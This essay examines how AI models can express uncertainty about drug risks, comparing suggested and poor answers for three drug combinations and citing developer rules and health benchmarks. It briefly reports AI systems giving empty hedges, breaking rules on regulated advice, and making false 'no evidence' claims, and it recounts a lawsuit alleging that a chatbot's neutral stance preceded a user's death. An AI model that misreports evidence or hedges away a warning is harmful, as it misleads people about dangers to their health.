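OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from errors, along with giving people the information they need to make their own decisions. Since its first version, the Spec has ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is hard to apply to the risk of taking psilocybin with lithium, because nobody knows the right answer. It works if the model instead answers a question about the research, since "no trial has tested this" is either right or wrong.

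The February 2025 version also suggested using "I'm not sure" for limits in the model's own knowledge, and other phrases for questions on which experts disagree or too little public information exists. This separates what the model doesn't know from what the field hasn't settled, but it groups contested questions with unstudied ones. The advice was also easy to override because, as *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes, *Express uncertainty* was only a guideline, the lowest level of rule.

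In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The clarification could matter for drugs, because someone who asks how to combine two drugs "since nobody has found a problem" is relying on an unsupported premise if nobody has looked.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says its model Claude should admit when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and should avoid sounding more or less confident than it is. It also says unhelpful answers have real downsides. A calibrated model could still answer "I don't know" about taking psilocybin with lithium, which would be true but would leave out that searches have found no trial of the combination.

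A published rule is only weak evidence of what a model does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested whether models followed their developers' rules, using each developer's own model as the judge. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but it followed some important ones less often, including the rule against giving regulated advice, such as advice that only a licensed doctor should give.

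Nelson's parents object to another of OpenAI's rules, alleging that the Spec told ChatGPT to "inform, not influence" on topics including drug use. The rule is reasonable for a debate about drug policy, but when a mixture can stop someone's breathing, a model should try to influence the person.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores models on 5,000 health conversations using criteria written by 262 physicians. An answer gains points for each good feature and loses points for each harmful one. One group of conversations tests how models respond to uncertainty, and models should hedge only where there is real doubt. The physicians distinguished uncertainty that more information about the patient could reduce from uncertainty that would remain.

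This part of HealthBench separates missing facts about a patient from the limits of medicine. It doesn't separate either from what the model has failed to learn, and "would remain" covers both disagreement between good studies and a complete lack of studies. A model could therefore do well on this part and still confuse paracetamol's situation with psilocybin's.

### An answer in five parts

A model can cover all three cases with the same five parts, although it will not need every part each time.

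| Part | Known risk | Contested risk | Unstudied question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is known | The harm and its rough size | What the studies agree on | Any reports of harm |
| Whether anyone has studied it | Yes, and how well | Yes, and they disagree | No study found, with where and when the model searched |
| Why not | Not needed | Replace with why they disagree | The likeliest reason, in a sentence |
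| Indirect evidence | Rarely needed | Only if it helps to settle the dispute | Often most of the evidence |
| What to do meanwhile | Firm advice | Advice that counts the cost of going without the drug | Firm advice, even if the risk is uncertain |

The advice should come first if a delay could be dangerous. The following answers contain no doses, because a general answer can't account for a person's other drugs, illnesses or tolerance.

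**Opioids with benzodiazepines**

| Suggested answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|
| Don't take an opioid and a benzodiazepine together unless a doctor who knows about both has prescribed them. Together they can stop your breathing, and alcohol makes that more likely. The evidence for this is strong. In one US state, about 1 in 1,400 patients prescribed both died of an overdose each year, compared with about 1 in 14,000 prescribed only an opioid. Differences between the patients probably explain part of that gap. If you already take both regularly, don't stop either one suddenly. Ask your doctor or pharmacist today. If someone who has taken them is hard to wake or breathing slowly, call an ambulance and give naloxone if you have it. | I'm not sure, but combining these medicines may carry some risks. Everyone responds differently, and more research is needed. AI can make mistakes, so please consult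 a professional. |

The bad answer hedges a harm that is hardly in doubt, though it contains nothing false. Kim and colleagues found that people are less likely to accept hedged answers, even when those answers are right. The suggested answer hedges what is uncertain, which is how much of the gap in deaths the benzodiazepine causes.

It gives both death rates because readers couldn't tell from "ten times the risk" alone how common these deaths are. It includes advice for people who already take both drugs because someone frightened by the warning might stop a benzodiazepine suddenly, which can cause seizures. Naloxone reverses the effects of the opioid but not the benzodiazepine, so someone who overdoses on both also needs an ambulance.

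**Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism**

| Suggested answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|
| Taking paracetamol in pregnancy may have little or no effect on autism. Researchers have studied this in millions of children, but they disagree about the results. Autism is slightly more common in children whose mothers took the drug, yet the largest study found no difference when it compared brothers and sisters, so family background may explain the link. Critics argue that its records missed many mothers who took paracetamol, which could hide a small effect. Less is known about taking it for months. A high fever can be harmful in pregnancy, so don't leave one untreated because of this worry. Use paracetamol for no longer than you need it, and call your midwife or doctor about a fever or about pain that doesn't go away. | Some studies link paracetamol to autism and others don't. There is no conclusive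 evidence either way, so it is safest to avoid it while pregnant. |

The first sentence shows which way the evidence leans, using GRADE's standard wording for low certainty. "No conclusive evidence either way" could equally describe evidence from two small studies or data on millions of children.

The suggested answer also explains what the dispute is about. People tend to trust experts less when the experts disagree, and an unexplained disagreement can sound like incompetence. A reader who knows the argument is about missing records can see why both sides hold their views. The bad answer's advice leaves out what happens to a woman whose fever goes untreated.

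Some researchers would object that the suggested answer gives critics too much space, because most large studies point towards little or no effect. Others would want it to begin with the association. Starting with the best estimate and then giving the strongest objection seems fairer than giving both sides equal weight.

**Psilocybin with lithium**

| Suggested answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|
| Don't take psilocybin while you are on lithium, and don't stop lithium in order to take it. The combination might cause seizures. I searched PubMed and the US trial registry today and found no trial of the two together, and nobody seems to know how likely a seizure is. Psilocybin trials have usually excluded people with bipolar disorder, and US law makes the research slower. In one collection of 62 online reports about lithium and psychedelics, 29 described a seizure, but only six of the 62 involved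 psilocybin. The true rate is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about a seizure than about an ordinary evening. The lack of trials doesn't mean that the risk is small. If someone has taken both and has a seizure, call an ambulance. | There is no evidence that psilocybin is dangerous with lithium. I'm not sure, though, so you may want to be careful. |

A model should write "I searched today" only if it did. The bad answer's first sentence could mean that researchers tested the combination and found nothing, and it leaves out the seizure reports. The answer's second sentence hedges the advice as well as the risk. Some readers take an AI's caution for legal self-protection, so they could easily ignore the advice.

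Readers may remember "29 of 62" as a 47% chance of a seizure, but leaving it out would make the evidence sound like a rumour. The sentence about who posts online is meant to keep readers from misreading the figure, though nobody knows whether it would.

### What researchers have tested on readers

The table compares the wording in these answers with the experiments described earlier.

| Feature of the answers | Tested on readers? |
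|---|---|
| Stating how certain the evidence is | Yes, for eye protection and glasses against COVID-19. Plain wording helped understanding |
| Explaining what a gap could mean for the reader | Yes, for choices between two drugs. It changed what people chose |
| Avoiding hedges on well-supported answers | Partly. People accepted fewer right answers when a model hedged |
| Firm advice beside an uncertain risk | No |
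| "I found no trial" instead of "I don't know" | No |
| The reason nobody ran the study | No |
| Explaining a dispute instead of only mentioning it | No |
| All five parts together | No |

Most of the untested features distinguish an unstudied question from a contested one. They rest on reasoning about what readers need, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Accurate answers can fail to help the people who use them. Gringras cites a randomised trial in which people who used language models for medical advice did no better than a control group, although the models alone identified the condition 94.9% of the time.

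### Is an unstudied drug dangerous until proved safe?

Companies have to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before they can sell it, and a cautious model could apply the same rule to any unstudied drug or combination. A person wrongly warned off a drug misses an experience or uses another treatment, but one who is wrongly reassured could die. People also tend to assume that evidence is fairly good when they aren't told its quality, so a neutral answer may reassure them more than it should.

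A thousand common drugs make 499,500 possible pairs, and researchers have tested only a small fraction of them in trials. If a model called every untested pair dangerous, its warning about psilocybin and lithium would be hard to pick out from hundreds of thousands of warnings with no evidence to support them. People who had already taken some of those pairs without trouble would have good reason to ignore the lithium warning too.

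Supporters of default caution could answer that they only want it for drugs people don't need. That rule is much better, because it would discourage someone from trying a new psychedelic at a party without frightening a patient off an antibiotic. But it still treats all unstudied recreational drugs alike, even though an untested relative of fentanyl is far more worrying than an untested relative of caffeine. A person who is going to take something anyway needs to know that.

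A model should therefore base its advice on what similar drugs do, how bad the possible harm is and what the person would lose by going without. It can advise against a drug even when the evidence against it is weak, as the answer about lithium does. But it should call the drug "untested" or "possibly dangerous", because calling it "dangerous" would imply that somebody has measured the risk.

### Is it political to mention the law?

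If a model doesn't explain why evidence is missing, readers may guess. They may assume that experts thought a study was unnecessary, which would be reassuring, or that a company hid the results, which would be alarming. If the reason is a legal obstacle, saying so can prevent both mistakes.

"Prohibition blocked the research" is a familiar argument for changing the law, so a reader who supports the law may distrust the rest of the answer, including the warning, and a reader who opposes it may conclude that officials exaggerated the danger. The claim can also be wrong. For example, the lack of a trial with lithium is probably due more to sponsors' caution than to the law.

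Leaving out the law would also be slanted, because the law made the research slower and more expensive. The answer about lithium mentions the exclusion of patients first and the law second, in one sentence, without judging whether the law is right. This fits OpenAI's rule that its models should assume an objective point of view, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists. For a drug whose patent has expired, the same sentence should mention money instead.

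### How much detail is too much?

Each suggested answer is about 110 to 150 words long. Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations of about that length made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Adding a margin of error can also make a plain statement of certainty harder to understand. In an emergency, such as when a friend is hard to wake, people won't read a paragraph about confounding.

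But short answers leave out information readers could use to judge the claim. People made better use of a model's answers when it described precisely what it had done, and they changed their choice of drug when a sentence explained what a gap in the evidence could mean for them. Both explanations were specific, unlike the tinnitus summaries, where adding another problem with the studies made little difference.

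What a model says first probably matters more than how many words it uses. For psilocybin with lithium, it could begin with this 29-word version: "Don't take psilocybin while you are on lithium. People have reported seizures, I found no trial of the combination, and nobody seems to know how large the risk is." It could then offer more detail. The short version should also tell anyone who might stop lithium not to, which is worth the extra length.

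A short answer can become misleading in a long conversation. According to the complaint, as reported by PPC Land, Nelson sent ChatGPT about 1,400 messages a month before his death. A model that gives the full explanation once and then replies briefly needs to keep the warning in its brief replies.

### Should a model search before saying that no study exists?

PPC Land reports that, according to the complaint, Nelson told his mother ChatGPT had to be right because it could draw on the whole internet. Someone who believes that will take "there are no studies" as the result of a complete search, even if the model answered from memory. Memory is a poor basis for that claim, because when Wang and Chen tested GPT-5 without giving it the reviews, about 70% of its "no evidence" answers were wrong according to their answer key.

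Searching also has drawbacks. It takes time, which matters in an emergency, and a quick search can miss a study that uses another name for the drug. It may also find papers that look relevant but answer a different question. Reading such papers helped GPT-5 much less than reading the right review. And "I searched and found nothing" could sound more reassuring than "I don't know", because the reader may think the model searched for evidence of harm rather than for trials.

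A model should search carefully rather than rely on memory, and it should name the databases it searched and the date. If it finds no trial, it should say so and make clear that this doesn't mean the drug is safe. If it can't search, it can write "I don't know of any trial, but I haven't searched for one", which gives the reader a reason to ask a pharmacist.

The rule should apply only to claims that research is missing. A model that already has good grounds to warn someone about opioids and benzodiazepines should give the warning immediately and look up the death rates afterwards.
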